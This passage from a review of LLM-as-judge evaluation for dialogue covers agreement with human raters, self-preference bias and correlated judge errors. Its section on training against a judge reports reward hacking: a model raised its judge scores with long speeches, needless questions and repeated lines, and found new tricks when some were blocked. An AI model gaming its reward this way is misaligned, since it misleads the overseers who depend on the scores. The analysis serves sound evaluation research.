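The averages are close. On single replies, the correlations between a model and a person ranged from 0.29 to 0.54, compared with 0.44 between the two people. These correlations are far higher than those for BLEU, which were close to zero, but Zhang and Traum overstate them by calling them very high. They also found no significant difference between human–model and human–human agreement, but the test used so few replies that it could have missed a large difference.

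In *StoryMI*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much less agreement. They had six language models write counselling sessions in the style of motivational interviewing, which helps clients find their own reasons to change. Two annotators with backgrounds in clinical psychology rated 120 sessions, as did two models, OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano and Zhipu's GLM-5.

| Pearson r with the experts | GPT-5-Nano | GLM-5 |
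|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Depth | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Keeping to the method | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Coherence | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Naturalness | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Empathy | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures for depth and progress. With 120 sessions, a correlation below about 0.18 can't be distinguished from zero. The experts agreed well on whether a session kept to the method, with a weighted kappa of 0.79, so disagreement between them doesn't explain the judges' failure on that measure.

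The worst figure comes from Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *SLMEval*. They studied a to-do list app that writes users a morning pep talk and recommends ways to organise their tasks. Crowd workers compared messages from about 11 models, making 360 comparisons for each use. G-Eval's ranking of the models had a Spearman correlation with the crowd's ranking of 0.41 for pep talks and −0.55 for recommendations.

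A ranking of 11 models gives only 11 data points, so the 95% intervals are wide, roughly −0.25 to 0.81 for the correlation of 0.41 and −0.86 to 0.08 for the correlation of −0.55. G-Eval clearly wasn't a dependable judge of recommendations, but the study doesn't establish that it gave higher scores to the messages people disliked.

Daynauth and colleagues' own method uses a small judge, a compressed version of Llama 3.1, and corrects it with human comparisons. Each chatbot i gets a weight pᵢ based on how often people preferred it. When the judge compares two replies and gives them scores Sᵢ and Sⱼ, chatbot i wins if

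$$p_i S_i > p_j S_j$$

A chatbot with a weight of 0.12 and a score of 7 (product 0.84) therefore ranks above one with a weight of 0.08 and a score of 9 (0.72). The corrected rankings correlated with people's at 0.48 and 0.57. But the weights already include people's opinions of each chatbot, and the paper doesn't describe keeping the comparisons used for the weights separate from those used for the test. It also gives no result for the small judge without the correction, so it can't show how much the judge contributed.

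The three studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. Zhang and Traum found close agreement in average scores, and one of their three sources was a person who wrote noticeably better replies than two weak chatbots. On single replies, their correlations are similar to those for depth and progress in StoryMI. In SLMEval, most of the models were similar in size, which makes them harder to rank, and crowd workers had to judge advice about other people's tasks.

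The quality that a judge has to assess also makes a large difference. These results are for large or recent models:

| Study | What the judge assessed | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) | Whether a reply broke a specific rule | κ = 0.71 |
| *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) | Naturalness of a dialogue about code | κ = 0.70 |
| *Dialogue SWE-Bench* | Coherence of the same dialogues | κ = 0.51 |
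| *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) | Which of two dialogues a user would prefer | κ = 0.34 |
| *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) | How guarded a reply was | r = 0.60 |
| The same study | How deferential a reply was | r = 0.14 |

Judges do best when a question has a visible answer, such as whether a reply broke a stated rule. No quality is reliably easy to judge, since naturalness gave one of the best results with dialogues about code and almost the worst with counselling sessions. The figures in the last two rows are probably too high, because the researchers chose replies with a wide range of judge scores.

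The 0.34 is still higher than the agreement among the people in that study, who had a kappa of 0.19. But a test can easily make a judge look better than people by accident. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), Claude Opus 5 matched the majority of five experts on 89% of its judgments about spoken conversations, while pairs of experts agreed 77% to 88% of the time. As with UniEval and the USR grades, the judge was compared with a steadier target than the people were. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds the same problem in tests of judges that grade computer code. Pooling the labels of people who disagree often makes a judge appear to match or surpass them.

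### What happens when a model trains against its judge

A judge that agrees reasonably well with its teacher on ordinary replies can still fail once another model is trained to get high scores from it. This happened in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, which used Qwen2.5-3B as the judge in place of Claude Opus 4.5 because the two models' scores for similarity of meaning and completeness of information had correlations above 0.5. Both measures compare a reply with what a person actually said next, so the evaluation was reference-based.

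The researchers also compared Opus with human annotations of 50 replies. Its correlations were above 0.5 on the same two measures, but only 0.34 for intentionality and 0.35 for style, so they left intentionality and style out of the training. With 50 replies, the interval around 0.34 runs from about 0.07 to 0.56, and the ranking of the four measures is uncertain. Even with two correlations just above 0.5, the small judge's correlation with people could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 1, by the formula for a and b.

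The researchers then trained another copy of Qwen2.5-3B to write the next line of a conversation, using the small judge's scores as the reward. They compared it with copies trained on the real replies instead. They measured the probability each model assigned to real replies that weren't in its training data, and had two people choose between each model's replies and the real ones.

| What the model learned from | Mean log-probability of real replies | Win rate against the real reply |
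|---|---|---|
| No further training | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's scores | −4.4 | won none |
| Judge's scores, with reasoning before the reply | −10.2 | won none |
| Real replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Real replies, with reasoning before the reply | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose during training to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it, while the replies became less like a person's. This is called reward hacking. The models wrote long speeches, asked needless questions, put several alternative replies in brackets, or repeated the last few lines of the conversation. When the researchers blocked some of these behaviours and added a reward based on length, the models developed other ways to raise their scores.

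The tricks worked less well on Opus, although the two judges had agreed on the 100 replies used to compare them. Those replies can't have included many like the strange ones that training later produced. Correlation with the teacher on ordinary replies is therefore weak evidence that a small judge is safe to use as a reward.

### Judges that favour related models

A shared bias can also raise a small judge's agreement with its teacher without bringing either closer to people's judgments. *Preference Leakage* examines one such bias, a judge's preference for models trained on its own text. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 requests, and the researchers trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the trained copies, called students, against each other.

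The leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini does. The average is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that. The researchers calculate the same percentage for Gemini's student and average the two results.

For Mistral-7B, the score was 23.6% with GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% with Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% with GPT-4o and Llama. If the students are evenly matched, a score of 23.6% means that each wins about 62% of the time with one judge and 38% with the other. The score near zero could mean that GPT-4o and Llama judged fairly, or that both favored the same features in both students' answers.

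The bias weakened as the judge and the source of the training text became less closely related:

| Source of the student's training text | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| A model from another series in the family, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 | 2.8% |

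The smallest students benefited most. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers when asked, but using a model to rewrite the answers without their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

The researchers also compared GPT-4's verdicts with people's on pairs where one answer came from a model, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, that had learned from OpenAI's models. GPT-4's rate of wrongly preferring that model's answer was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of wrongly rejecting it. Changing the prompt didn't help, but adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

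A bias learned from GPT-4 matters most when a judge compares different chatbots. Soda-Eval avoids much of this problem because GPT-3.5 wrote every reply, so a general bias toward its style would raise all the scores together and hardly change a correlation. On a leaderboard, a small judge with GPT-4's biases could favour the same chatbots as GPT-4 and appear to confirm its rankings.

Judges can favour models similar to themselves even when the two aren't teacher and student. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.84 between the scores judges gave other models and how similar those models' behaviour was to the judge's. Similar models also tend to be more accurate, but some of the effect remained after the researchers allowed for that, and it was larger for judges with fewer than 32 billion parameters. *Correlated Errors in Large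 Language Models* (2025) describes how this can happen with factual questions. A judge marks a chatbot's wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Judges therefore overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially related ones, and understated that of stronger models.

### How often judges make the same mistakes

Researchers sometimes use two or three teachers and treat their agreement as a sign that the grades are right. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested that idea on 400 pairs of answers with known better choices. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where n is the number of judges and ρ̄ is the average correlation between their errors:

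$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{3}{1+2\times 0.56} \approx 1.4$$

Three teachers from three companies thus provided little more independent evidence than one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) similarly found that language models and a cheaper kind of judge agreed more with each other than with the human labels.

Hossain and colleagues also tested small judges, with more encouraging results. Their five models, which included Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, had about 4 to 9 billion parameters. They were right only 66% of the time, but the correlation between their errors and those of six large judges averaged just 0.07. These figures imply that when a large judge was wrong, a small one was also wrong roughly 43% of the time, not much more than its usual 34%. When a small judge disagreed with a large one, the small judge was usually wrong. The small judges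 were used as released. A judge trained to copy a teacher's grades may well share more of the teacher's errors, but the study didn't test one.
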